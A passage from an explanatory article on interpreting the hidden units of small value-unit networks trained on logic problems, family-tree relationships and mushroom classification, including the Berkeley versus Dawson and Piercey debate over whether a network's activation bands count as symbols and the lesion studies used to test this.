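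The omission also suggests that the comparison with the textbook was genuine. In all 48 valid modus ponens problems, the second letter has the same sign in the conclusion. If the researchers had calculated the definite features of those 48 problems as a group, they would have found all five conditions, whatever the network was doing. The missing condition shows that they worked from the individual bands, which also contain other problems.

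The agreement on the other conditions is less impressive than it looks, though. In the training set, the second letter recurs in the conclusion whenever the first letter recurs in the second premise. That condition is therefore as redundant as the missing one, and would appear in the "rule" even if no hidden unit compared the second letter with the one in the conclusion. The remaining three conditions are the connective, the place where the first letter recurs, and its sign there. These facts determine the answer, so any network that solved all 576 problems would have to distinguish valid modus ponens by them or by others equivalent to them in the training set. The bands add evidence about how this network divided the work among its hidden units.

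### Default rules and unreadable bands

For some of the other problems, the network's solution looked less like the rules in a logic textbook. Among the rules that the Alberta group identified, Bechtel and Abrahamsen distinguish classical rules of logic from new "default" rules. Under one default rule, an argument with OR and no other notable features is a valid alternative syllogism.

The textbook rule for a valid alternative syllogism requires one premise that offers two alternatives, another that denies one of them, and a conclusion that asserts the remaining one. Under the default rule, an OR argument counts as valid unless some hidden unit responds to a feature that marks it as something else. Band B of unit 3 could supply part of that evidence, since all 12 of its members are invalid OR arguments.

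Both rules can give the right answers for the training problems, but they may disagree on others. For example, the argument "A or B; C; therefore D" is invalid because its second premise and conclusion are unrelated to its first premise. If no hidden unit responded to it, a network with the default rule would accept it as valid.

Dawson, Medler and Berkeley argued in *PDP networks can provide models that are not mere implementations* (1997) that the inside of a network can have a "very classical appearance" and still provide a new theory of how the task is done. The default rules are relevant to whether the theory is new, because a network that merely implemented the textbook rules would not have them.

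None of the accounts gives the exact number of interpretable bands. According to the abstract of the 1995 paper, "almost all" bands could be given featural interpretations, while Berkeley later wrote that "most" had definite features. Bechtel and Abrahamsen add that two of the ten hidden units had only uninterpretable bands. These statements are compatible if the two units had few bands between them, but counting bands makes the analysis look more complete than it is. In unit 3, for example, two of the three bands have definite features, but the band without them contains 456 of the 576 problems (79%).

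Bechtel and Abrahamsen also suggest that the uninterpretable bands may have helped the network in ways "too nuanced to capture in a few simple rules". They see some justification for treating the readable part of the network's knowledge as rules. But they point out that each hidden unit tends to respond to several aspects of a problem, and each aspect tends to affect several units, so they describe the network as perhaps implementing rules without being a set of rules itself.

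### Whether the network uses what the bands show

If the network uses a band's definite feature, the feature helps cause the hidden unit's activation, and that activation affects the answer. Unit 3 shows that the first condition can fail, because a feature may appear in a band only through its link with another feature. The second may fail for bands A and B of unit 8, which correspond perfectly to two connectives but may be too close together to make much difference to the outputs.

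Examining the weights can answer some of these questions. For instance, if the inputs for the second letter had weights near zero in unit 3, that letter's recurrence in the second premise could not be what turned the unit on. The weights from unit 8 to the output units would show how much the gap between bands A and B matters. Researchers can also remove a hidden unit and see which answers change, as the group later did with networks trained on these problems.

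New arguments would test the modus ponens "rule" more directly. Training used all 576 problems, but the input code allows others, which a researcher could present to the trained network without changing its weights. If the network ignores the sign of the conclusion, as its "rule" implies, it should classify "If A then B; A; therefore not B" as valid modus ponens. It should also classify "If A then B; A; therefore C" as valid modus ponens if it checks only the connective and the first letter, but not if it uses the rule's other condition, that the second letter recurs in the conclusion.

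## The family-tree network

Most bands in the network that Piercey and Dawson trained on family relationships had no obvious meaning, whereas many bands in the logic network stood for something a logician would recognize, such as a connective. One band in the family network contained questions about Arthur's wife, Margaret's husband and Victoria's brother. The network still answered every question correctly, so the researchers had to explain how it used such bands to identify a particular person.

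### The questions and their code

The task comes from Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, whose network learned 100 of the 104 relationships in two family trees of the same shape. Given a person and a relationship, such as "James, father", the network had to name James's father. Piercey and Dawson used six families, each with 12 people arranged as follows:

| Generation | Person code 001 | Person code 010 | Person code 100 |
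|---|---|---|---|
| First (01) | Christopher, Penelope | Andrew, Christine | |
| Second (10) | Arthur, Margaret | James, Victoria | Charles, Jennifer |
| Third (11) | Colin, Charlotte | | |

Each cell contains a man and a woman, who are married in the first two generations and siblings in the third. Arthur and Victoria are the children of Christopher and Penelope. James and Jennifer are the children of Andrew and Christine, and Colin and Charlotte are the children of James and Victoria. The other five families have the same structure.

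The network has 21 input units. Nine encode the person in the question, with three bits for the family (001 to 110), one for gender (1 for male), two for the generation and three for the person code. The other 12 represent the relationships, and exactly one of them is on. Nine output units give the answer in the same code as the person in the question. If the tree above is family 1, three of the codes are:

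| | Family | Gender | Generation | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria | 001 | 0 | 10 | 010 |
| Christopher, her father | 001 | 1 | 01 | 001 |
| Margaret and Jennifer, Colin's aunts | 001 | 0 | 10 | 101 |

The last row shows why each person code has only one bit on. For aunts and uncles, the network must represent two people at once, which it can do by turning on both of their bits.

A tree has 144 combinations of a person and a relationship, but only 52 have an answer within the tree. For example, nobody in the tree is Christopher's father. Six families therefore give 312 questions. With six hidden value units and a learning rate of 0.001, the network needed 2,734 sweeps, or about 853,000 presentations of a question, before every output unit scored a hit on every question. All 312 questions were in the training set, so this result does not show whether the network could answer a new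 one.

### The two units for the family

All six hidden units had clear bands, 38 in total.

| Hidden unit | Bands | Questions in each band, from A onwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 52, 52, 52, 52, 52, 52 |
| 1 | 7 | 156, 36, 18, 24, 30, 12, 36 |
| 2 | 5 | 240, 12, 24, 12, 24 |
| 3 | 7 | 66, 96, 24, 36, 6, 24, 60 |
| 4 | 4 | 156, 52, 52, 52 |
| 5 | 9 | 156, 72, 12, 6, 12, 24, 6, 12, 12 |

Units 0 and 4 respond only to the family. Each band of unit 0 contains all the questions about one family. Unit 4 has separate bands for families 1, 6 and 5, while families 2, 3 and 4 share its zero band.

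Those three families have the codes 010, 011 and 100, which do not look like a natural group. The Gaussian can put them together because it is low on both sides of its peak. Piercey and Dawson did not publish the trained weights, but weights of 1, −1.5 and −0.7 on the three family inputs, zero on all the others and μ at 0 would produce the same grouping:

| Family | Code | Net input | Activation | Band of unit 4 |
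|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001 | −0.7 | 0.21 | B |
| 2 | 010 | −1.5 | 0.00 | A |
| 3 | 011 | −2.2 | 0.00 | A |
| 4 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.04 | A |
| 5 | 101 | 0.3 | 0.75 | D |
| 6 | 110 | −0.5 | 0.46 | C |

Families 2 and 3 fall below the peak and family 4 above it.

The answer always belongs to the same family as the person in the question, so to identify the family the network only has to copy three input bits to three output units. Piercey and Dawson compare this part of the network to a 3-2-3 encoder, which encodes three bits in two hidden units and reconstructs them at the output. They consider it important that the network learned which bits encoded the family, because this left the other four hidden units free to represent the structure that all six trees share. The designers had made this fairly easy to learn, though, by giving the family its own bits and using the same code for the answer.

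Unit 0 already separates all six families, but the network also needs unit 4 because an output value unit that received a signal only from unit 0 could respond to just one continuous range of unit 0's activation. From A to F, the bands of unit 0 contain families 3, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 4. If the letters run from low to high activation, as they seem to in the logic network, the families whose first bit is on occupy the three highest bands, which form one range. The families whose second bit is on are in bands A, C and E, with other families between them. Unit 0 therefore cannot supply the second bit by itself, but the signal from unit 4 can shift the families in between outside the range to which the output unit responds.

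Piercey and Dawson write that without unit 0, the network would give the wrong family for a question about family 5, even though unit 4 has a band for that family alone. They do not report removing unit 0 to test this.

The bands support part of the claim. Without unit 0, nothing in the hidden layer would distinguish families 2, 3 and 4, so the network could correctly identify at most one of them. The bands alone don't show whether the claim holds for family 5, because that depends on how strongly unit 0 contributes to each output unit's net input.

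A unit's bands can be a poor guide to the effect of removing it. In *Functional localization and double dissociations*, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) silenced hidden units one at a time in other networks, including a value-unit network trained on the logic problems. One unit in that network was tuned to both IF...THEN and NOT BOTH...AND. Silencing this unit made the network fail all 192 IF...THEN problems but none of the NOT BOTH...AND problems.

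### How broad bands can identify one person

The other four hidden units ignore the family and help to find the right position in the tree. Piercey and Dawson describe them as an example of coarse coding, in which each unit responds to a broad range of things but the ranges overlap, so that several responses together can be precise. Neuroscientists use the same idea to explain hyperacuity, the ability of a perceptual system to make finer distinctions than any of its components can. None of the four units has a band for each person. That would be what Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a local representation, in which each thing has its own computing element.

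Piercey and Dawson illustrate this with the question "Who is the father of the female person 2 of generation 2?" In the tree above, she is Victoria. The question falls in one band of each of the four units:

| Hidden unit | Band | Published description, with names in place of codes | People who fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Not an aunt and not an uncle | Everyone except Arthur, Margaret, Charles and Jennifer |
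| 2 | B | Mother or father of Victoria | Christopher and Penelope |
| 3 | D | Wife or husband of Andrew or Christine; father or mother of James or Victoria | Christopher, Penelope, Andrew and Christine |
| 5 | A | Nephew, uncle, brother, father, son or husband | All six men |

Only Christopher fits all four descriptions. If the question is instead who Victoria's mother is, the bands of units 1, 2 and 3 stay the same, but unit 5 changes from band A to band H. Band H contains questions about the mothers of James and Victoria, so only Penelope fits all four descriptions. Piercey and Dawson conclude that the bands act as subsymbols, which the output units combine into what a symbolic theory would represent as a single name.

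Band B of unit 2 already narrows the answer to Victoria's parents, and unit 5 then chooses between them. Units 1 and 3 add nothing, so the example is less impressive than it looks. The paper's numbers also make the bands sound broader than they are. For instance, Piercey and Dawson describe band A of unit 1 as picking out 156 different individuals, but the six families have only 72 members. The band contains 156 questions, many of which have the same answer.

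### Sorting the bands by their answers

The published descriptions mostly concern the question: which relationship it asks about, and whose. Some bands become much simpler when sorted by the answer.

Band A of unit 2 is the clearest case. It contains 240 of the 312 questions, and its published description is "No definite features". The unit's other four bands contain the remaining 72 questions, which are about the spouses of people in the first generation and the parents of people in the second. These are exactly the questions whose answers belong to the first generation, so band A must contain every question whose answer belongs to the second or third generation.

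The largest bands of units 1 and 5 have equally simple descriptions, and each matches one bit of the answer:

| Hidden unit | Answer to every question in band A | Questions | Output bit that must be on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone in generation 1 or 3 | 156 | Second generation bit |
| 2 | Someone in generation 2 or 3 | 240 | First generation bit |
| 5 | Male | 156 | Gender bit |

The result for unit 1 requires a small correction to the published band descriptions. The description of band G also covers the question about Victoria's father, which Piercey and Dawson place in band A. The descriptions match the number of questions in every band if the parents of James and Victoria are left out of band G and their spouses are counted in band G but not in band E.

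The shape of the Gaussian may explain why the bands line up with the output bits. An output value unit turns on fully at only one net input, so it helps if all the questions that should turn it on produce the same activation in a hidden unit. The other questions can produce any activation that is different enough. Unit 5 fits this pattern, since all questions with male answers fall in one band and those with female answers are spread over eight. The output unit for gender could ignore the differences between those eight bands, but one would have to examine the weights to know whether it does.

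The smaller bands of units 1 and 2 mostly separate couples. In unit 2, the answers in bands B and C are Christopher or Penelope, and those in D and E are Andrew or Christine. In unit 1, the answers in bands D, F and G are James or Victoria, those in E are Charles or Jennifer, and those in C are Arthur or Margaret. Band C contains Arthur's wife, Margaret's husband and Victoria's brother, so its members do have something in common. Band B of unit 1 fits the pattern less well because it contains both questions whose answer is Arthur alone and questions about the aunts and uncles of Colin and Charlotte.

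"Who is Colin's sister?" is a better illustration of coarse coding than the published example. The question falls in band A of unit 1, which limits the answer to generations 1 and 3, and in band A of unit 2, which limits it to generations 2 and 3. Together these bands leave only Colin and Charlotte. The question also falls in a band of unit 5 that has only female answers, which leaves Charlotte. The three bands contain 156, 240 and 72 questions, so none of them is close to identifying her by itself.

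Judging by the bands, unit 3 has a smaller role. The questions "Who is Christopher's son?" and "Who are Colin's uncles?" fall in the same bands of units 1, 2 and 5, but the answer to the first is Arthur and the answer to the second is Arthur and Charles. Unit 3 separates them by putting the question about the son in band C, which contains only questions about sons. Unit 3 is needed for 24 questions of this kind. Units 1, 2 and 5, together with the two family units, are enough to determine the answers to the remaining 288.

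### Descriptions that explain and descriptions that list

Piercey and Dawson looked for definite features with the 1995 method, but many of the descriptions they published are alternatives joined by "or". Some of these still fit the original definition. In band B of unit 2, which contains the questions about Victoria's father and mother, six bits that encode Victoria are constant and ten relationship bits are always off. The bits for "father" and "mother" are always opposite, which the description expresses as "or". These 16 unary features and one binary feature fit all 12 questions in the band and no others.

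Other bands have definite features that are true of every member but also true of many questions outside the band. For example, all 156 questions in band A of unit 1 have the two unary features "not an aunt" and "not an uncle", but so do 288 of the full set of 312 questions.

Band D of unit 3 shows why the researchers needed longer descriptions. Its definite features include a person code of 010, two generation bits that are always opposite, and eight of the relationship bits always being off. These features fit 48 questions, but the band contains only 36, because the questions about James's wife and Victoria's husband fall elsewhere. To exclude those questions, the description has to join two conditions: the spouse of someone with code 010 in the first generation, or a parent of someone with code 010 in the second. This description is accurate, but it does not explain why the unit treats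 the two kinds of question alike.

In the most extreme cases, a band contains a single question, repeated for the six families. Band E of unit 3 is described as "brother of Victoria", which is the question itself. The published description of band C of unit 1 is only slightly better, since it gives three alternatives for three questions. Some of the lists are also incomplete, since the 12 questions about uncles fit none of the seven descriptions published for unit 3.

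Sorting by answer reveals a common property among the members of band C of unit 1, and it does the same for several other bands. It does not work for band F of unit 3, where the answers are James, Arthur and Margaret, who do not form an obvious group within the second generation. Trying one way of sorting after another until something fits also risks producing accidental matches. The exact match between three large bands and three output bits is hard to attribute to chance, but a small band could easily fit an interpretation by accident.

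A description is more credible if it predicts where a new question will fall. Three family bits allow eight codes, and training used only six, so a researcher could ask the trained network about Victoria's father in a family with the unused code 111. If the family doesn't affect units 1, 2, 3 and 5, the question should fall in the same four bands as it does for the trained families. Testing the descriptions of positions in the tree would require a new network, trained without one of the 52 questions. Suppose the missing question was "Who is Jennifer's husband?" and the new network developed a band for answers with the code 100 in the second generation. Unlike a list of the band's training questions, that description predicts that the missing question will fall in the band.

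## The dispute over whether bands are symbols

Berkeley and Dawson published the analysis of the logic network together, but they later disagreed about how to interpret its bands. Berkeley argued that a band that stands for a connective works much like a symbol in a conventional computer program. Dawson and Piercey, who had found few bands with such simple meanings in the family-tree network, replied that bands show how networks differ from conventional programs.

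The dispute mattered to philosophers because networks seemed to offer an alternative to the classical theory of the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that theory treats the mind as something like a digital computer processing a symbolic language. If a trained network also processes symbols, it is less of an alternative to the classical theory.

### Smolensky's subsymbols

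Both sides started from Smolensky's distinction between symbols and subsymbols in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). In a traditional model of the mind, a symbol refers to something, and the program manipulates it, for instance by fetching it from memory in a single step. In a network, the activities of individual units take the place of symbols. Smolensky called these activities subsymbols because it usually takes many of them to represent what one symbol represents. The network multiplies them by weights and adds the results, and it may take a great many of these calculations to accomplish what a traditional model does in one memory fetch.

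A symbolic program might represent a cup with the symbol CUP, while a network might represent it with activity in several units, one of which responds to handles.

Smolensky thought researchers could still find symbols in a network by combining its subsymbols into a higher-level description. At that level the network might appear to follow strict rules, but he expected its behaviour to depart from them in places because it works by satisfying many numerical constraints at once. Berkeley saw the logic network as a good place to look for the link between the two levels, because logic problems are a standard example of a symbolic task.

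### What "mere implementation" means

Smolensky also rejected a compromise that supporters of symbolic models often proposed. They accepted networks as a fast, fault-tolerant way to run conventional AI programs, or as a clue to how the brain might run Lisp, a programming language then common in AI. On this view, a network merely implements a symbolic theory. The theory gives the steps of the computation, and the network is one of many machines that could carry them out. A psychologist who already had the theory would learn nothing more about reasoning from the network.

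A network that gives the same answers as a theory does not necessarily implement it, because different procedures can give the same answers. Berkeley's example in *Connectionism Reconsidered* is multiplication *à la russe*, which he says pocket calculators use instead of the school method. To multiply 13 by 12 this way, one halves 13 repeatedly, dropping any remainder, which gives the list 13, 6, 3 and 1. One then doubles 12 as many times, which gives 12, 24, 48 and 96. The numbers in the second list that line up with odd numbers in the first (12, 48 and 96) add up to 156.

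Berkeley borrows two terms from Zenon Pylyshyn, a defender of the classical theory. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same answers, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. A mere implementation of a theory is strongly equivalent to it.

Dawson, Medler and Berkeley claimed in 1997 that a network with a classical appearance could provide a new theory, meaning that it was more than an implementation. A classical appearance is in some tension with novelty, because a network's rules add less the closer they are to the textbook's. The logic network's default rules best support the claim, because a network that uses them is only weakly equivalent to the textbook procedure.

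A new procedure is not yet a good theory of human reasoning, though. Berkeley writes that researchers should also compare a model with people on behaviour that nobody designed into the model. For example, someone who used the default rule for OR might accept "A or B; C; therefore D", and researchers could easily test this.

Berkeley also suggests that the traditional rules of inference may be the only successful way to determine validity. That seems wrong, because the default rules work for the training problems and truth tables work for propositional arguments in general. A truth table checks every combination of true and false, without using rules of inference.

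### Berkeley's argument from the connective detector

Berkeley first presented his own argument in a 1997 talk, which he published in 2000. It has five steps:

1. Subsymbols are the activities of individual units.
2. Each dot in a jittered density plot is the activity of one unit, so it is a subsymbol.
3. Each dot in the plot for hidden unit 8 denotes the connective of the problem that produced it.
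4. Anything that can designate or denote is a symbol.
5. The dots for unit 8 are therefore both subsymbols and symbols.

The fourth step is a definition that Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon proposed in 1993. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau objected that a symbol must also have "combinatorial power", the ability to combine with others to form larger expressions. Berkeley accepts that the dots fail this stricter test and doesn't try to choose between the definitions. He concludes only that if Vera and Simon's broader definition is right, symbols and subsymbols may differ less than people had supposed. In his closing sentence, however, he goes further and finds "suggestive evidence" that networks are symbolic systems.

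The logic network shows what combinatorial power would require. In a language of symbols, one IF...THEN can occur inside another, as in "If B follows from A, then C". The network cannot represent such a sentence because it has input units for only one connective. It also uses separate input units, with separate weights, for the letter A in the first premise and in the conclusion, whereas a program could use the same symbol in both places.

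The first and third steps of the argument do not fit together well. Smolensky's subsymbols are usually smaller than the concepts people use consciously, but logicians think consciously about connectives. If a single activity denotes a connective, one could equally conclude that it is not a subsymbol in Smolensky's full sense. The example would then show that networks can contain representations that are not subsymbolic, but not that subsymbols in general resemble symbols.

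Generalizing from unit 8 to networks as a whole is also a large step, since Berkeley himself says that this unit was not typical. In *Connectionism Reconsidered*, he points out that any network that solves these problems must take account of the connective, so this information should be expected somewhere in the hidden layer. It is surprising, though, that one unit separated all three connectives so neatly.

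### The reply from Dawson and Piercey

Piercey and Dawson responded to the talk in 1999 and called its conclusion premature. They argued that bands with local interpretations, such as "the connective is OR", are rare in value-unit networks. In most of the networks they had analysed, only combinations of bands in several units had a symbolic interpretation, as in the coarse coding of people in the family-tree network.

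They also argued that Berkeley had looked only at what bands represent and ignored what the network does with them. Even where a band denotes a connective, the output units do not join it to other bands or parse the result as a program would. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, describe network units as typically doing little more than summing their input and changing state accordingly. Piercey and Dawson quote Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that the feature "has a handle" is not a constituent of CUP in the way that the word "Mary" is a constituent of "John loves Mary". "Mary" is the same word in "Mary loves John", and a rule of grammar can move it from one position to the other.

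This objection is consistent with Smolensky's definition, which covers both what subsymbols represent and how the network processes them. Eliasmith and Bechtel (2003), in *Symbolic versus Subsymbolic Computation and Representation*, also say that symbolic and subsymbolic approaches differ in both respects.

Vera and Simon could answer with their view that any pairing of a situation with an action can be written as one or more "productions", rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that". One could write such rules for the logic network, with combinations of bands as the situations and answers as the actions. But one could do the same for a thermostat, so being able to write the rules doesn't tell us much about how a system works.

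Dawson and Piercey developed their reply in a longer 2001 paper, using two networks, one of which was Berkeley's. They added that a band may mean something quite different to a researcher than it does to the output units. Unit 8 may be an example, since its bands for OR and IF...THEN are probably too close together to affect the output units very differently.

### What fails when a unit is removed

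Dawson and Piercey supported this argument with lesion studies. If a unit's label correctly describes its role, removing the unit should damage the answers that depend on the labelled property. If different answers fail, the label reflects what the researcher sees more than what the network uses.

Medler and colleagues, who included Dawson, published lesion results for every hidden unit in two new logic networks in 2005. One network had nine hidden value units and the other had nine hidden sigmoid units. The researchers held one unit at a time at zero activation, presented all 576 problems again, and counted the wrong answers. They reported labels for two units in each network that responded to connectives:

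| Network and unit | Connectives in the unit's label | Wrong on OR | Wrong on IF...THEN | Wrong on NOT BOTH...AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value units, H5 | IF...THEN, NOT BOTH...AND | 0 | 192 | 0 |
| Value units, H6 | NOT BOTH...AND | 0 | 0 | 192 |
| Sigmoid units, H2 | IF...THEN, OR | 167 | 150 | 0 |
| Sigmoid units, H8 | IF...THEN, NOT BOTH...AND | 0 | 163 | 144 |

There are 192 problems with each connective. In every row, the network made no errors on problems whose connective is missing from the unit's label. One would expect this if the unit was already close to zero for those problems, because silencing it would then change very little.

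The mismatch is in the first row, since the network could do without H5 for NOT BOTH...AND problems. The labels of H5 and H6 together suggest why. Suppose each unit is on for the connectives in its label and off for the others:

| Connective | H5 and H6 intact | H5 silenced | H6 silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | off, off | off, off | off, off |
| IF...THEN | on, off | off, off | on, off |
| NOT BOTH...AND | on, on | off, on | on, off |

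With H5 silenced, IF...THEN and OR problems produce the same pair of activities, so these units no longer distinguish the two. NOT BOTH...AND problems still produce a distinct pair. With H6 silenced, NOT BOTH...AND problems instead become indistinguishable from IF...THEN problems. The connectives that lose their distinctive pair are exactly the ones the network got wrong.

If this explanation is right, H5's label was accurate, and the mistake was to predict the damage from one label at a time. That supports Dawson and Piercey's view that researchers should interpret combinations of bands. It does not show that the individual bands lack the content Berkeley attributed to them, since a conventional program may also keep working without one variable if another holds the same information.

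The rest of the value-unit network showed a less clear pattern. Silencing H2 caused 48 errors for each connective, and silencing H3 caused 59 to 67 for each. H8 in this network had no interpretable structure, and silencing it caused no errors.

Medler and colleagues also tested labels on an artificial task with a rule and an exception. A network had to copy eight bits, but flip the last three whenever the first four were all 0 or all 1. In one network, ten of the 16 hidden units represented single input bits, three represented the exceptional patterns, and three had no clear interpretation. Silencing nine of the ten single-bit units raised the error rate more on ordinary patterns than on exceptions, by 25 to 43 percentage points. Silencing the tenth affected both kinds equally or not at all. Silencing the three exception units raised the error rate more on exceptions, by 31 to 50 points.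 Silencing the three units without a clear interpretation made little difference.

These labels predicted the kind of damage well, although the network was only one of 20 trained on the task. Predicting the amount of damage did not require labels. In the value-unit logic network, the variance of a unit's activations accounted for 81% of the variation in the number of errors after the unit was removed, compared with only 13% in the sigmoid network.

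### The objection about thresholds

Berkeley replied to Dawson and Piercey in a 2006 paper, listed in his *Curriculum Vitae* as "Moving the Goal Posts". He repeated their lesion studies and concluded that the effects were an artifact of their threshold function, the rule for turning an output unit's activation into an answer. The significant effects disappeared when he used a threshold function much closer to the one in the original studies.

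An example shows how the threshold could matter. Suppose unit 8 connects with a weight of 2 to an output value unit that should be on, and that this output unit's net input is exactly μ before the lesion. The table gives the output after two different lesions, calculated from the mean activations of unit 8's bands.

| Connective | Unit 8 before the lesion | Output with unit 8 held at 0 | Output with unit 8 held at its mean, 0.32 |
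|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| IF...THEN | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| NOT BOTH...AND | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

With unit 8 held at 0 and any output above 0.5 counted as on, the network fails only on NOT BOTH...AND problems. If the output must reach 0.9, as in the group's usual training criterion, the network also fails on IF...THEN problems. The same lesion could therefore support the label "detects NOT BOTH...AND" or "detects NOT BOTH...AND and IF...THEN", depending on the scoring.

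The last column shows that the kind of lesion also matters. Holding the unit at its mean activation makes OR problems fail at the 0.5 threshold, but holding it at zero barely affects them because zero is already close to the unit's normal response to OR. Silencing a unit is therefore a poor way to test what its zero band means. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) found that researchers had damaged networks in many ways, including removing units and adding noise to their activations, and had often assumed without testing that the methods were equivalent.

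Berkeley has a good objection to any conclusion that depends on a single threshold. It may also affect some of the figures from Medler and colleagues, who forced the network to choose an answer. If they used one cut-off between 0.1 and 0.9, applying the stricter training criterion instead could add errors but not remove any. The 192 failures after the removal of H5 would remain, but some of the zero error counts beside them might rise, and the mismatch for NOT BOTH...AND depends on one of those zeros.

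However, the objection does not affect the argument about operations, because the output units combine bands by weighted sums whatever threshold a researcher uses to score the result. A lack of lesion effects would not show that Berkeley was right about the bands either, because the remaining units might compensate for the missing one.

### The definition and the experiment

The two sides agreed on most of the facts about the logic network, including that unit 8's bands matched the three connectives and that the output units worked by numerical calculation. Whether this makes the bands symbols depends on whether denoting something is enough to be a symbol. Lesioning the network can't settle that question, because Vera and Simon's definition would apply to unit 8 even if the rest of the network didn't use its output.

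Other definitions require more than either side discussed. *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, for example, begins its definition of a symbol system with a set of *arbitrary* physical tokens, such as scratches on paper or holes in a tape. Unit 8's activations are not arbitrary, because their order matters. IF...THEN lies between the other two connectives, so an output value unit that received a signal only from unit 8 could not respond to both OR and NOT BOTH...AND without also responding to IF...THEN. A program that used the words "red", "green" and "blue" for the connectives would not have this limitation.

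Berkeley returned to the definition in his 2008 paper *What the <0.70, 1.17, 0.99, 1.07> is a Symbol?*. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists no further reply to Dawson and Piercey. For understanding a network, I think it is more useful to ask whether a band's content predicts how the network behaves, which an experiment can answer.

Giving unit 8 the wrong activation would be a better experiment than silencing it. A researcher could present "A or B; A; therefore not B", an invalid alternative syllogism, and hold the unit at 0.82, its usual activation for NOT BOTH...AND. If the output units relied on unit 8 alone to identify the connective, they should classify the argument as a valid disjunctive syllogism, which is the correct answer for "Not both A and B; A; therefore not B". More probably, the other units that respond to the connective would conflict with unit 8. The researcher could then change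 their activations one at a time until the answer switched, to find which combination of bands represents the connective for the output units.

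## Networks for mushrooms, card selection and music

A year after Piercey and Dawson called it premature to treat bands as symbols, Dawson, Medler and three colleagues claimed to have translated a symbolic theory exactly into a network of value units. The theory was a set of rules for deciding whether a mushroom is edible. Dawson's group also trained networks on Wason's selection task, a test of reasoning, and on musical chords. Jittered density plots helped with some of this work, but they were rarely enough to explain a whole network.

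### Mushrooms classified by their bands

The mushroom data set, which Schlimmer published in 1987, describes 8,124 hypothetical mushrooms from 23 species. Each description gives 21 features, such as odour, gill size and habitat. Of these mushrooms, 4,208 are edible. The other 3,916 are poisonous or of unknown edibility, and the network had to reject both.

Dawson and Medler described a network in 1996 with four hidden value units and one output unit, which had to be on for edible mushrooms and off for the rest. The network learned the task in 108 sweeps. All four hidden units had clear bands, and almost all of the bands had definite features.

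Some of the bands were easy to interpret. Two bands of unit 1 contained only mushrooms with a foul odour, which are poisonous. One band of unit 0 contained only mushrooms that smelled of almond or anise, which are edible. The bands of unit 2 were much harder to interpret. There were at least 11, and one of them contained both edible and poisonous mushrooms. Its members shared ten features and also met several conditions that linked bruises, odour, gill spacing and spore colour.

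Combinations of bands were easier to interpret. Of the edible mushrooms, 4,064 (almost 97%) fell in the lowest band of every hidden unit. Dawson and Medler concluded that the network classified them as edible because it detected no signs that they were poisonous.

This default comes largely from how the researchers set up the network. They fixed the output unit's μ at 0 throughout training. When the hidden units are all close to zero, the output unit's net input is also close to 0, so the unit turns on, which means "edible". If the researchers had used 1 for poisonous mushrooms instead, hidden activations near zero would have meant "poisonous". With the coding they chose, training still had to find weights that kept the hidden units near zero for most edible mushrooms, but it could not have made that pattern mean "poisonous".

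The remaining 144 edible mushrooms activated both unit 0 and unit 2. Dawson and Medler describe the output unit as a logical AND of these two signals. With μ at 0, the output unit turns on when the signals nearly cancel, leaving a net input within about 0.18 of zero. Unit 2 responds to some groups that mix edible and poisonous mushrooms, and unit 0 therefore seems to correct for this by cancelling unit 2's signal for the edible ones.

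### Teaching a network to give reasons

The 2000 study started from a symbolic theory, a decision tree that the researchers built for the same mushrooms using a standard algorithm, ID3 (Dawson, 2013, *Mind Body World*). In a decision tree, each answer to a question leads either to a classification or to another question. Five questions were enough to classify every mushroom, and the tree could reach a decision in nine ways.

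The researchers then trained a network with 21 input units, five hidden value units and ten output units. One output unit gave the classification. The other nine represented the nine ways of reaching a decision, and the network had to turn on the right one. For a mushroom that smelled of anise, for example, it had to turn on the unit for "edible" and the unit for "edible because of the answer to question 1". This technique, called extra output learning, trains a network to produce both an answer and the reason for it.

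Training took 8,699 sweeps, about 80 times as many as for the 1996 network. The two networks also differed in size, so the extra outputs may not account for all of the additional sweeps.

To interpret the hidden layer, the researchers represented each mushroom by its five hidden-unit activations and grouped the mushrooms by k-means clustering. They used 12 clusters, the smallest number for which all the mushrooms in each cluster produced the same output response. They then rewrote the tree as nine productions, or "if...then" rules, and found that each cluster matched exactly one of them.

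| Production | Classification | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Odour is almond or anise | Edible | 2, 3 |
| Any other odour | Poisonous | 1 |
| No odour; spore print is not white, green or purple | Edible | 9 |
| No odour; spore print is green or purple | Poisonous | 6 |
| No odour; white spore print; broad gills | Edible | 4 |
| No odour; white spore print; narrow gills; fibrous stalk above the ring | Edible | 7, 11 |
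| The same, but with a silky or scaly stalk | Poisonous | 5 |
| The same, but with a smooth stalk and no bruises | Edible | 8, 12 |
| The same, but with a smooth stalk and bruises | Poisonous | 10 |

The method may have guaranteed this relationship, which Dawson calls "amazing". If "output response" covers all ten output units, mushrooms with different reasons cannot share a cluster, because the outputs include the reasons. Every cluster must then match a single production, whatever the hidden units do. The number of clusters is more informative, because the hidden layer could have split the mushrooms for each reason into dozens of groups. Six of the nine reasons needed only one cluster each, and the other three needed two.

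The researchers also trained a second network without the extra outputs, and it solved the problem by a different algorithm. They took this as evidence that the first network was a translation of the tree. The comparison shows that the extra outputs affected the solution. But a network trained only to classify mushrooms as edible or inedible does not have to distinguish the nine reasons, so a difference was likely even if the first network was not a translation of the tree.

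The translation also leaves out the order in which the tree checks features. The tree checks spore colour only if the mushroom has no odour, while the network receives all 21 features at once. One could test whether the network follows the same rules by changing features that the tree does not check for a given mushroom. If a mushroom smells of almond, for instance, changing its spore colour or gill size should not affect the network's answer or its reason.

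Dawson calls the result "very strong support" for Vera and Simon's view that productions can describe networks, though he adds that one network cannot establish this in general. The productions matched states of the whole hidden layer, so the result does not conflict with his earlier objection to Berkeley, which concerned the bands of individual units.

### Wason's selection task

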